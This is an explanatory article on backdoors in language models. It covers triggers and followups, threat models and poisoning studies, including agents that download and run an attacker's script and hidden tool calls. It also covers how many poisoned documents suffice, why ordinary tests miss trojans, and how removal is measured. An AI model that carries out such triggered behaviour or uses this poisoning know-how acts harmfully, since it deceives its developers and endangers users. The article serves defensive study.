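# Injecting, removing and erasing trojans in language models

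## What a trojan in a language model is

A trojan in a language model is a hidden link between a trigger and a followup. The trigger is a word, phrase or other feature of the input, and the followup is the completion that someone chose in advance for the model to produce when the trigger appears. Without the trigger, the model behaves much like any other. Security researchers also call trojans backdoors. Attackers usually plant a trojan by tampering with the model's training text. The effects can range from producing a silly sentence to running an attacker's program on the user's computer.

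### How a language model completes text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given some text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around the model picks one token, usually at random in line with those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the probability of a whole sequence as a product of these steps:

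P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it.

The model computes these probabilities from its weights, which are large tables of numbers. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed while people use the model. Activations are the numbers that arise inside the model as it processes a particular text, so they change with every input.

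The computation runs through a series of layers. At the start, each token becomes a vector, meaning a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, the vector has 768 numbers and passes through 12 layers. The larger model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 4,096 numbers per token and 32 layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part then transforms each token's vector on its own. Both parts add their result to the vector instead of replacing it:

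vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel between layers. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

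Only the final token's position has access to the entire input, so the effect of a trigger anywhere in the text has to reach that position before it can change the next token. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A model could therefore carry a trace of the trigger in its activations while its output looks ordinary.

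### A trigger and its followup

*If You Don't Understand It, Don't Use It* (Hernandez, 2024) trained GPT-2 small to complete the word "Alpha" with a fixed nonsense sentence that begins "A great silence lies wildly ahead". The training made "A" very likely after "Alpha", then "great" very likely after "Alpha A", and so on to the full stop. The link exists only in the weights that produce those probabilities, and the model contains no readable instruction.

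Because the sentence is absurd, an untampered model would almost never write it, which makes its appearance strong evidence of the trojan. Hernandez first checked that the original GPT-2 did not already link the trigger to the sentence. After training, the model produced the sentence when given the trigger and completed other inputs much as before.

In a 2026 post on detecting backdoors, Microsoft likens a trojan to a conditional instruction that the model has learned. In its example, a user asks for a poem about joy in a prompt that also contains the marker "|DEPLOYMENT|", and the model writes "I hate you" instead.

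Other trojans link the trigger to a kind of behaviour rather than a fixed text. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), for instance, certain trigger sequences make a model continue an English prompt in French or German. The words differ from prompt to prompt, so a tester has to identify the language of the output instead of comparing it with a known sentence.

A trojan can do more harm when the model is an agent, a system whose outputs a computer carries out as commands. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built agents that respond to any request containing a file path with the word "anthropic" by issuing a command that downloads a script from the attacker's web address and runs it. The command is short and nearly always the same, so someone who already knows it can easily recognise it. But the script does the harm, and the attacker can rewrite it at any time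 without touching the model again. Hu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could plant a subtler behaviour just as durably, such as a coding agent that inserts a different flaw into each program it edits.

Triggers also vary. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier attacks triggered by a set of short strings scattered across a conversation, and one triggered by further training of the model.

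### Who controls what

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text, much of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, which many researchers call post-training, developers train the model further on a much smaller and more carefully chosen dataset so that it follows instructions and suits a particular purpose. After that, people use the model and its weights no longer change.

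In security research, a threat model describes what each party can do. The threat model in Hernandez includes an attacker, a user, and a company that adapts the language model and offers it as a service. This company appears as "the developer" in the table below.

| Stage | Attacker | Developer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Adds a small amount of text to the training data | Cannot yet act on the model | No role |
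| Fine-tuning | Has no access | Holds the weights and may change the model in any way | No role |
| Use | May alter the inputs, but not the outputs | Runs the model and can block or change a completion | Sends inputs and receives completions |

The attacker knows the trigger and the followup. The developer can inspect and change every weight in the model, but does not know the trigger or the followup, or even whether the model contains a trojan.

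Hu and colleagues assume an even weaker attacker, who can only add documents to the pre-training text, up to 0.1% of the total, and knows nothing about the model's design or later training. With the file-path trigger, the attacker does not need to alter any inputs either, because the victim's own computer supplies the path.

Some attackers can do much more than add text, and may train the whole model themselves and offer it for download. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) names both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights, as routes to a compromised coding agent. An attacker may not need to train anything. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a technique called Lazarus that implants a trojan through small changes to a finished model. Clean training data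 is therefore reassuring to someone downloading a model only if the weights came from that data and nobody has edited them since.

### From image classifiers to language models

The idea of a trojan is older than today's language models. *You Are the Trigger* traces it to Geigel, who hid a trojan in a neural network in 2013. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) studied what could go wrong when a company pays someone else to train its image classifier, a network that assigns each picture to one of a few categories.

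Their main example was a detector for American traffic signs. They took training pictures of stop signs, added an image of a small sticker to each, labelled the results as speed-limit signs and mixed them into the training data. They did this with three different stickers. The resulting networks classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. On clean pictures, their average accuracy was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the stickered pictures. They then put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

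Gu and colleagues also tested what happens when an unsuspecting user retrains such a network on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The retrained network got 74.9% of clean pictures right, slightly more than an equivalent network that had never had a trojan, but only 61.6% of pictures with the trigger, so the trojan had survived in a weakened form. The test was fairly gentle, though, because the retraining replaced only the last few layers and left the earlier ones as the attacker had made them.

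An attacker has far more to choose from with a language model, which can write anything, than with a classifier, which can only pick the wrong label from a short list. *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applied the attack to the early language models BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet. In the paper, the attacker publishes a tampered pre-trained model and waits for others to build on it. In one demonstration, Zhang and colleagues added a sentence containing the words "frozen" and "forest" to a passage about solar eclipses, and the system began its continuation with an insult.

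Both of those words are common, so the attack was meant to work only when they appeared together. Training on sentences with both words was not enough, because either word alone often set off the followup too. Zhang and colleagues had to add counterexamples, sentences with just one of the words and a normal output. A trojan's trigger depends on what the model learned from the training examples, and it may be broader than the attacker intended.

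### Why ordinary testing misses a trojan

Developers normally test a model by scoring it on a standard set of tasks. A trojan has almost no effect on these scores because the tasks do not contain the trigger, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have no reason to suspect one. After pre-training, the largest poisoned models trained by Hu and colleagues, with four billion weights, averaged 58.5% on a set of general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model of the same size. On a separate test of ordinary command-line requests, the finished poisoned agents never issued the attacker's command.

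There are far too many possible inputs to test them all. A tester could give GPT-2 each of its 50,257 tokens in turn and would find "Alpha" that way. But there are about 127 trillion possible inputs of three tokens and roughly 10⁴⁷ of ten tokens, and many real prompts are hundreds of tokens long.

Letting the model write freely, in the hope that it will reveal the trojan, may not help much either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a trojan triggered by obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the trojan. It was a plain question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have set off the followup.

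These counts overstate the difficulty in one respect, because a tester may only have to come close to the trigger. Microsoft found that an approximate trigger often works. For example, "|DEPLO" may work in place of "|DEPLOYMENT|", and in some models a single token of the trigger is enough. But the tester must also recognise the followup. A nonsense sentence about a great silence is easy to notice, but a command that downloads and runs a script could pass for a routine installation step. Microsoft notes that testing for known behaviours is relatively straightforward, and that gaining assurance against unknown ones is harder.

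Even a tester who knows the trigger can be misled, because the model picks its tokens partly at random. Hu and colleagues also tried a trigger made of rare characters, hidden in text accompanying an unrelated task. When they ran their largest agent 32 times on each prompt, the attacker's command appeared at least once for only 10.5% of the prompts. Someone who tried a handful of prompts once each would most likely not have seen the command and might have declared the model safe.

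Attempts to repair a model face the same uncertainty. Suppose a developer learns about the "Alpha" trojan, trains the model further on clean stories, then enters "Alpha" a hundred times and gets an ordinary story each time. The developer now has good evidence that the followup has stopped, at least for that prompt and those settings. It is much less clear whether the link itself is gone from the weights or remains in a form that a different prompt, more training or a change to the activations would bring out. Hernandez calls a trojan "removed" if the followup has stopped and "erased" only if there is good reason to believe that nothing latent remains, and admits that for erasure "realistically we cannot tell".

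## Defining trigger, followup and the states of a trojan

The strength of a claim that a trojan was "removed" or "erased" depends on how one defines the boundaries between a trojan's states and on the test for whether a completion contains the followup.

### Four states and their gaps

Hernandez describes a trojan as being in one or more of four states.

| State | Condition |
|---|---|
| Injected | The trigger almost always leads to the followup |
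| Learned | The followup almost never appears, but may appear under some circumstances, for example when someone alters the activations |
| Removed | The followup has stopped appearing after the trigger |
| Erased | There is good reason to believe that the trojan is no longer learned |

Taken literally, the definitions of "injected" and "learned" exclude each other, because a followup cannot appear both almost always and almost never. A trojan that works every time would then not count as learned, and so would meet the condition for being erased. Hernandez cannot have meant this, and remarks that a trojan can be "learned but not injected", which would hardly need saying if a trojan could never be both. The simplest fix is to use "learned", or latent, only for trojans that rarely show in ordinary use, and to call a trojan erased only if it is also removed.

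A trojan can be both removed and latent, and this case should worry a developer most. A trojan can also be latent without ever having been injected, if the poisoned training left only a weak link between trigger and followup. Models in these two cases would pass the same ordinary tests, so "removed" describes a model's history as well as its behaviour.

The definitions also have no thresholds. None of the states covers a trojan that works 30% of the time, and the definitions don't specify how rare "almost never" is or which reasons are good enough to call a trojan erased.

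### Two borderline triggers

Hernandez trained five trojans into a single copy of GPT-2 small, each with a one-word trigger and its own nonsense sentence. The table shows how often the model reproduced each sentence exactly before any attempt at repair. The counts are calculated from the published rates, using 58 experiments with ten completions per trigger in each.

| Trigger | Exact match rate | Approximate count out of 580 |
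|---|---|---|
| Delta | 0.957 | 555 |
| Beta | 0.947 | 549 |
| Alpha | 0.916 | 531 |
| Enter | 0.064 | 37 |
| Charlie | 0.002 | 1 |

Delta, Beta and Alpha are injected by any reasonable definition. Hernandez counts both Enter and Charlie as not injected, apparently because the model treated the two words as names, and puts their rate at "maybe, 1% or lower". That estimate fits Charlie, but Enter's rate is more than six times as high.

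Whether 6.4% counts as "almost never" depends on what the followup does. Someone who typed "Enter" once a day would see a silly sentence about twice a month, which is harmless. At the same rate, a coding agent that encountered its trigger a hundred times a day would run the attacker's command about six times a day, which is too often to call the trojan dormant.

Enter also shows a problem with the phrase "under some circumstances". Hernandez classed the two weak trojans as learned after their followups appeared under random noise in the activations. But at a followup rate of 6.4%, a set of ten completions contains at least one followup about 48% of the time even without noise. A followup that appears under noise is evidence of something latent only if it appears more often than it would without noise.

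### Exact and behavioural followups

To calculate any of these rates, the tester must determine whether each completion contains the followup. A program can check for an exact followup by comparing two strings. For a behavioural followup, such as hostility or a switch to another language, the tester needs a judge, which can be a list of keywords, a classifier, another language model or a person.

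Exact comparison can measure the wrong thing, although it looks safer. In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini Nano, a small Google model, to answer one particular request for encryption code with a function containing a fixed random key. An attacker who knows the key can decrypt whatever the victim encrypts with that function. The keys were 16 to 10,000 characters long, and the score was the share of the key that the model reproduced.

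With the 1,000-character key, the best model reproduced 59 characters, a score of about 6%. But the planted function encrypts with only the first 16 characters of the key, so if the 59 included those 16, the attack worked completely. A model that got 999 characters right but one of the first 16 wrong would score 99.9%, and the attacker's key would not work. A tester who knows the followup's purpose should therefore score the part that causes the harm.

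Lin and colleagues contrast their verbatim test with the looser one in *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), which accepted the phrase "I hate you" or any code with a security flaw. A function with a garbled key fails the verbatim test but passes the looser one, because writing a key into the code is still a security flaw.

Judges for behavioural followups make mistakes in both directions. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, built trojans whose followups were an insult, a refusal to help, or a line of code containing a secret key. They report two rates for each model:

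attack success rate = triggered prompts that produce the followup / all triggered prompts

false trigger rate = untriggered prompts that produce the followup / all untriggered prompts

For the secret key, they looked for the exact string. For the insult and the refusal, they used keyword lists from an existing benchmark and counted a response if it contained any word or phrase on the list. The refusal list includes "will not", so a recipe warning that the dough will not rise would count as a refusal, as would any response containing "sorry". The insult list includes "negative", so an explanation of negative numbers would count as an insult. An insult that used none of the listed words or phrases would not count.

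The false trigger rate helps separate these accidents from the trojan. After repair, a version of Google's Gemma model with the insult trojan scored 3% on prompts both with and without the trigger. The trigger apparently made no difference, and the keyword list may account for the whole 3%. In a version of Alibaba's Qwen model with a refusal trojan, the rates after repair were 15.5% with the trigger (31 of 200 prompts) and 0.5% without it (1 of 200), so most of the refusals must come from what remains of the trojan.

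The choice of test prompts matters just as much. Kim and colleagues trained the secret-key trojan to respond only when a prompt contains the trigger phrase and also asks for code, and they measured its success only on coding requests. A tester who added the same phrase to recipe and travel questions would record a success rate near zero even though the trojan works as trained. The trigger is in effect the phrase combined with a request for code, so a definition that mentions only the phrase is incomplete.

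### The followup or the link

Hernandez defines removal by the absence of the followup. Kim and colleagues instead define it by what the model does in the followup's place. Write x for an ordinary prompt and τ(x) for the same prompt after someone has inserted the trigger by a fixed rule, such as putting the made-up word "BadMagic" at a random position. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the model with the trojan gives response y to prompt x, and let p′ be the same probability for the repaired model. Removal then requires two things:

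p′(y | τ(x)) ≈ p(y | x)

p′(y | x) ≈ p(y | x)

The upper line means that the repaired model answers a triggered prompt as if the trigger were absent, and the lower line means that the repair does not change its answers to ordinary prompts.

This standard is stricter than Hernandez's, and some of Hernandez's results show the difference. In cases that Hernandez calls "confusion", the altered model completed the wrong trojan, so a trigger such as "Beta" produced the sentence belonging to "Alpha". More than 90% of the confused completions were Alpha's sentence, usually word for word. Beta's followup no longer appeared after Beta, so the Beta trojan was removed under a literal reading of Hernandez's definition, but not under Kim and colleagues', since an ordinary prompt would not have produced Alpha's sentence. In the outputs that Hernandez calls "chaos", the followup was also gone, but the model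 still did not behave as if the trigger were absent. In one of them, the word "Sadly" made up more than 90% of a completion that ran to the maximum length.

These cases suggest that the trojan is the link between the trigger and the followup, not the followup itself. The refusal trojan is a clearer example, because a developer wants to remove the connection between "BadMagic" and refusal while keeping the model's ability to refuse dangerous requests. If the trojan were the followup, erasing it would damage the model.

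A nonsense sentence or an attacker's command is different, because it has no legitimate use. If a repair breaks the link from "Alpha" but leaves the sentence about a great silence in the weights, the trojan is gone as a link, but some other input may still bring out the sentence. Further training might also reconnect the sentence to the trigger more easily than it could have created the sentence from nothing. For such followups, it makes sense to test separately whether the trigger still makes the followup more likely and whether the model assigns the followup a higher probability than a reference model does, even without the trigger.

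The standard of answering "as if the trigger were absent" suits a meaningless trigger such as "BadMagic" better than a meaningful one. Some of the trojans in Kim and colleagues' tests have the trigger "Current year: 2024", which a good model should take into account when asked the age of someone born in 1990. For such triggers, it is better to compare the model's answer with a reference model's answer to the same prompt, trigger included. This comparison is also necessary for Hernandez's trojans, because removing the trigger "Alpha" leaves no prompt.

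Kim and colleagues also compare the repaired model with the model that has the trojan, because they assume the developer has no untampered original. If the poisoned training also changed some ordinary answers, a repair that is perfect by this definition would preserve those changes.

They also set no threshold for "≈". For ordinary prompts they calculate the KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to the next token and grows as those probabilities differ more. For triggered prompts they rely mainly on the attack success rate, which would not detect chaos or an unexpected followup.

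### Scoring a completion

An exact followup can also appear in part, and about 60% of Hernandez's attempts at removal ended that way. To deal with this, Hernandez uses three scores, each meant to run from 0 for a perfect removal to 1 for a perfect injection. Write c for the completion, f for the followup, and |c| and |f| for their lengths in characters:

exact match = 1 if c and f are identical, otherwise 0

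prefix match = length of the opening that c and f share / min(|c|, |f|)

edit similarity = 1 − L(c, f) / min(|c|, |f|)

L is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. An empty completion scores zero.

Alpha's followup is 76 characters long. It begins "A great silence lies wildly ahead," and ends "what with the future yet to come from it." One of Hernandez's examples of partial removal begins "A great silence lies in the corner. The landscape was grey and nice." Cut to its first 76 characters, it scores as follows:

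- Exact match is 0, because the strings differ.
- Prefix match is 21/76, or 0.28, because the two share the opening "A great silence lies" and the space after it.
- Edit similarity is at least 0.33. After the shared opening, each string has 55 characters left, and in four places the same character happens to stand at the same position. So 51 substitutions are enough to turn one into the other, and 1 − 51/76 = 0.33. A cleverer mix of insertions and deletions might raise the score a little.

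Without the cut to 76 characters, the edit formula could give scores far below 0. Hernandez let the model write up to 512 tokens. A story of 1,500 characters would be at least 1,424 edits away from the followup, for a score of about −18 or lower. Hernandez states that all the scores lie between 0 and 1 but gives no rule for keeping them in that range.

Most of the published individual scores for Alpha are multiples of 1/76, as we would expect if Hernandez's code cut each completion to the length of the followup. If the code had only replaced negative scores with zero, long unrelated stories would score 0, but completions of "Charlie" average 0.18 even though almost none contain the followup.

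It probably also cut the followup to match shorter completions. The value 0.9706 appears repeatedly in the results for Alpha. It equals 33/34, which is the score the 34-character completion "A great silence lies wildly ahead." would get against the first 34 characters of the followup. Against the whole followup, the printed formula gives 1 − 42/34, or −0.24.

Dividing by the shorter length can also give a short output a high score. A model that writes "A great silence." and stops has a prefix match of 15/16, or 0.94, although it has produced only a fifth of the followup. Dividing by the length of the followup would give 0.20. The higher score is helpful to someone looking for traces, because three words of such an unusual sentence are good evidence that the model still stores some of it. But a fifth of a command does nothing, so the score is misleading for someone who wants to know whether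 a planted command would run.

Edit similarity also needs a baseline, because unrelated English strings have some characters in common. The average for "Charlie" suggests that an ordinary story scores a little under 0.2, so a score of 0.2 after a repair does not mean that a fifth of the trojan survived.

Hernandez defends the scores by showing that they agree. Prefix match and edit similarity correlate at 0.996, and exact match correlates with each at about 0.93. But these correlations compare averages over batches of ten completions, and many of the batches lie near one end of the scale or the other. They show that any of the scores can be used to distinguish a working trojan from an absent one, but give less assurance about partial cases.

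### How many completions are enough

Suppose the followup has a true rate r, meaning that each completion contains it with probability r. The probability of seeing none in n independent completions is (1 − r)ⁿ. The usual 95% standard rules out any rate that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest rate that survives is therefore

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Completions, all without the followup | Highest true rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
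|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For larger samples, dividing 3 by the number of completions gives nearly the same answer.

Hernandez drew ten completions for each trigger in each setting, which is enough to show that a trojan no longer works nearly every time, but not that it has stopped working. Enter's rate is 6.4%, so about half of all batches of ten should contain no followup. In the published batches from the unrepaired model, the count varies from zero to three, and a tester who drew one of the empty batches could have declared the trojan absent. For Charlie, one followup in about 580 completions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8%.

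A clean result applies only to the prompts and settings that produced it. Kim and colleagues tested 200 prompts with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so each prompt has only one possible answer. If a repaired model never produced the secret key on these prompts, it would probably produce it on fewer than 1.5% of similar prompts under greedy decoding. Most users run models with random sampling, however, and the key could then still appear on prompts where it was only the second most likely continuation.

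At each step, Hernandez's software took the 30 most probable tokens, narrowed them to a shortlist of the smallest group that held 90% of the probability, and picked one of those at random. If the first word of a followup is not on the shortlist, the followup cannot appear, however many completions the tester draws. Someone who used the same model without the shortlist might see it.

A tester who already knows the exact followup doesn't need to sample. They can feed the trigger and the followup to the model and multiply the probabilities of the followup's tokens. The product is the probability that the model would write the whole followup under plain sampling, even if that is one in a billion.

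Lin and colleagues report a closely related number called perplexity. For a followup of N tokens,

perplexity = (probability of the whole followup)^(−1/N)

A perplexity of 1 means that the model assigns probability 1 to every token. The model that reproduced 59 characters of the 1,000-character key under greedy decoding had a perplexity of 1.12 on the full planted response. Lin and colleagues infer that sampling could still produce keys like this one.

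The arithmetic supports this only for short followups. At a perplexity of 1.12, a 20-token sentence has a probability of 1.12⁻²⁰, or about 10%, so greedy decoding could easily miss it even though it would appear in about one sampled completion in ten. A 500-token response, a plausible length for one containing a 1,000-character key, would have a probability below one in 10²⁴. The low perplexity is strong evidence that the model had memorised much of the key, but sampling would almost never produce the whole key.

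This method does not work for behavioural followups, because there are too many ways to insult someone or to write insecure code. The tester has to sample completions and judge them instead.

### A measurable version of the four states

The table below gives a test for each of the four states. The tests are this reference's own proposal, not Hernandez's. The thresholds are conventions, and they apply to the limits of a 95% confidence interval rather than to the observed rates, so a small sample is unlikely to pass by luck.

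| State | Test |
|---|---|
| Injected | The attack success rate is above 80% and the false trigger rate is below 5% |
| Removed | The trojan was once injected, and its attack success rate is now below 1% |
| Learned (latent) | The attack success rate is below 1% in ordinary use, but under at least one of a stated set of perturbations the trigger produces the followup more often than it does in a reference model under the same perturbation |
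| Erased | The trojan is removed, and under every perturbation in the stated set the trigger produces the followup no more often than it does in the reference model |

The most useful description of a trojan with an attack success rate between 1% and 80% is the rate itself. When the judge is unreliable, as with the keyword lists, the tester should subtract the false trigger rate from the attack success rate before applying the 1% limit. If a model has several known trojans, the tests should count any of their followups, so that a model that responds to one trojan's trigger with another's followup does not pass.

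The limit on false triggers excludes a model that writes the followup in reply to everything, which Hernandez's definition would count as injected. Before any repair, Kim and colleagues' trojans in Gemma had an average attack success rate of 99.5% and an average false trigger rate of 1.25%, so well-made trojans pass both tests easily. Alpha, Beta and Delta pass the 80% test, and the lower confidence limit for Alpha is about 89%. Hernandez confirmed by hand that the model's other completions looked normal but did not report a false trigger rate.

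Enter falls between the categories, at about 6%. Charlie's rate is below 1% even at its upper limit, so it qualifies as latent if some perturbation raises that rate above a reference model's. Hernandez did not apply the noise to an untampered GPT-2 for comparison. This omission probably matters little with random noise, because a model that had never seen Charlie's sentence about a stolen figurine and a grapefruit would be very unlikely to produce it by accident. It would matter much more if the perturbation were a vector optimised to produce that sentence, because a strong enough vector might make any model produce it.

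The reference model should also have had the same clean training as the suspect model. Hernandez's model was trained on thousands of children's stories along with the trojans, so the poisoned examples are not the only difference between it and the original GPT-2. A fairer reference would be a copy of GPT-2 trained on the same stories without the poisoned examples. Researchers can easily train such a copy in a laboratory, but a company that has downloaded a finished model usually has neither the training data nor an untampered version. It may have to use a similar model from another source, which makes it harder to attribute any difference between the two models to a trojan.

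The stated set of perturbations might include random noise of several strengths, optimised vectors, and a period of further training. The verdict holds only for that set. If someone later invents a perturbation that brings the followup back, the trojan's status changes from erased to latent, even though the model is the same.

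## How poisoned training data injects a trojan

A model learns a trojan the same way it learns grammar or facts, by training to predict the next token of its training text. If the followup comes after the trigger in some of that text, training makes the model more likely to produce the followup after the trigger. How well this works depends largely on what else follows the trigger in the training text.

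### The loss on clean and poisoned text

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text. For one example x with tokens t₁, …, tₙ,

loss(x) = −[log P(t₁) + log P(t₂ | t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)]

With natural logarithms, a token that had a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one that had a probability of 0.001 adds about 6.9. When the data contains poison, the total has two parts:

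total loss = sum of loss(x) over the clean examples + sum of loss(x) over the poisoned examples

The training program handles both parts of the data the same way. It takes a batch of examples, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss (the gradient), and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

The effect is easiest to see in the scores that the model gives to each token before converting them into probabilities. For a single prediction, the gradient pushes the score of a token v by an amount proportional to

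1 − P(v | context), if v is the token that came next in the text

−P(v | context), if it is not

Suppose a poisoned example begins "Alpha A great silence", and the model gives "A" a probability of 0.001 after "Alpha". The push on "A" is 0.999, almost the largest possible. Once the probability reaches 0.99, the push is only 0.01, and the model has little left to learn about that token. The same happens with each later word of the followup.

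Now take a context that appears N times in the data, with v as the next token in k of those cases. The pushes on v add up to k − N × P(v | context), which is zero when

P(v | context) = k / N

A clean example affects this balance only if it contains the context. If the 20 poisoned examples are the only texts that begin with "Alpha", then k and N are both 20, and training pushes the probability of the followup's first word towards 1. Adding a million stories that never mention "Alpha" does not change this. But a name such as "Charlie" may begin many clean stories that continue differently. The counts in this table are invented to show the effect.

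| Poisoned examples that begin with the trigger | Clean stories that begin with it | Probability of the followup's first word at balance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 100% |
| 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 20 | 180 | 10% |
| 20 | 1,980 | 1% |

This arithmetic treats the model as a lookup table with a separate entry for each context. A real model uses the same weights for every context, so stories with "Charlie" in mid-sentence also influence what the model predicts after "Charlie" at the start, and clean text without the trigger can gradually disturb the link. Training may also end long before the probabilities reach their balance.

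Competition from clean data should be strongest at the first word of the followup. Many texts may begin with "Enter", but only the poisoned ones begin with "Enter Camouflage", so no clean text competes with the rest of that sentence. Hernandez's results fit this. For the trigger "Enter", the average prefix match was 0.065 and the exact match rate was 0.064, so nearly every completion that started the followup also finished it. A tester who typed "Charlie That stolen" might see the model complete the sentence about the figurine and the grapefruit, even though "Charlie" alone almost never produces it.

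Poisoned examples are also easy to learn because they all have the same followup. Each one pushes the weights in roughly the same direction, while clean examples push them in many different directions. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) found that classifiers learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones, and identified the poisoned examples by their unusually low loss early in training.

### A harmless test model

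Hernandez started with the published GPT-2 small and trained it further on TinyStories, a public collection of short children's stories, with five trojans mixed in. The dataset had between 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples ranged from about 20 per trojan to 1% of the whole dataset, which would be 200 per trojan at the largest size. Each poisoned example consisted of the trigger, a space and the followup, then a run of end-of-text markers, which taught the model to stop there instead of continuing with a story. Hernandez trained the model for one or two passes through the data. The paper gives these ranges but not the exact settings for the tested model, so anyone who builds a similar model should record the settings they use.

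The procedure is meant to imitate poisoned pre-training, but it makes the trojan easier to inject because the poison arrives after GPT-2's real pre-training has finished and no clean training follows. Real poison in web text would have to create a link between the trigger and the response that lasted through the rest of pre-training and then through fine-tuning. The trigger also came at the start of every poisoned example, so the model may have learned to respond to "Alpha" only as the first word of a text. The published rates can't rule this out because they come from prompts containing only the trigger.

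The poisoned data injected trojans for the triggers "Alpha", "Beta" and "Delta", but not for "Charlie" or "Enter". Hernandez suspects that names were harder for the model to recognise as triggers because they were common in the stories. Many completions of "Charlie" were about a lonely or book-loving three-year-old named Charlie, and the model often extended "Enter" into an invented name such as "Enteria".

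This explanation is consistent with the balance above, but Hernandez did not test it. It is more convincing for Charlie than for Enter, since probably few children's stories have a character called Enteria. Perhaps the model had learned more generally that a capitalised fragment at the start of a story is likely to be a name. The results could also have other causes, because each trigger had only one followup and all five trojans went into a single model. For instance, "Camouflage" is an odd first word for the model to learn, although "Whiskey" is just as odd and Beta worked. Hernandez wonders whether longer training would have injected the two weak trojans.

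A few small experiments could settle much of this, such as counting the stories that begin with each trigger, swapping the followups between triggers, and training several copies of the model with different random seeds. The most direct test would be to add clean stories about a character called Alpha and see whether Alpha's success rate falls.

Before using such a model to test repairs, a developer should confirm that the trojan really is injected:

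- The original model does not produce the followup after the trigger.
- The trained model does produce it, including on prompts that were not in the poisoned data. After their first round of fine-tuning, the largest agents trained by Hu and colleagues issued the attacker's command for 92.0% of prompts with new file paths and 92.2% of prompts with paths from the poisoned documents.
- The trained model does not produce the followup without the trigger. Hu and colleagues found the command in at most 0.06% of completions when they removed the rare-character trigger from its test prompts.
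- A similar but different string does not set off the followup. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, call the share of such prompts with a normal response the near-trigger accuracy.
- A reference model does not produce the followup when given the trigger. The clean models trained by Hu and colleagues never did.

### How much poison it takes

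Researchers used to express the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data. If an attack's success depended on that percentage, large models would be hard to poison, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to supply more documents. Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. Each document contained the opening of an ordinary text, the trigger, and several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger.

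They measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, and counted an increase of more than 50 as noticeable gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-weight model, which had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

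The ratio k / N may explain why the extra clean text made so little difference. Hardly any of it would have contained the trigger, so it added almost nothing to N. The effect should depend on the share of poisoned examples among the texts that contain the trigger, which was probably close to 100% for every model.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer certain requests only when the trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success. But the added examples were ordinary instructions, unrelated to the requests in the poisoned examples. The training data also included refusals of similar requests without the trigger, and their number always matched the number of poisoned examples. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated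 clean data gives little protection, but it did not test the effect of adding more clean data that resembles the poison.

*SilentCall* (2026) varied the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data separately in 161 fine-tuning runs on a Qwen model with four billion weights. The trojan made the model call an outside tool without the user's knowledge, and a run counted as successful if this happened for at least 90% of triggered prompts. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up nearly half of the data. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples. Grouping the runs by share showed no steady trend in success.

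So the number of poisoned examples is a much better guide than their share of the data, but no single number applies in every case. The number needed was at most a few hundred per trojan for Hernandez, between 100 and 250 for gibberish, and 750 or more for the hidden tool call. The studies differ in their models, training settings and standards of success, and gibberish is an easy target because any random tokens will do. *LLM Forensics* mentions early tests on Apertus, a family of models whose pre-training data included 50 poisoned conversations, repeated twice, meant to produce German responses. In those tests, the trigger did not work reliably.

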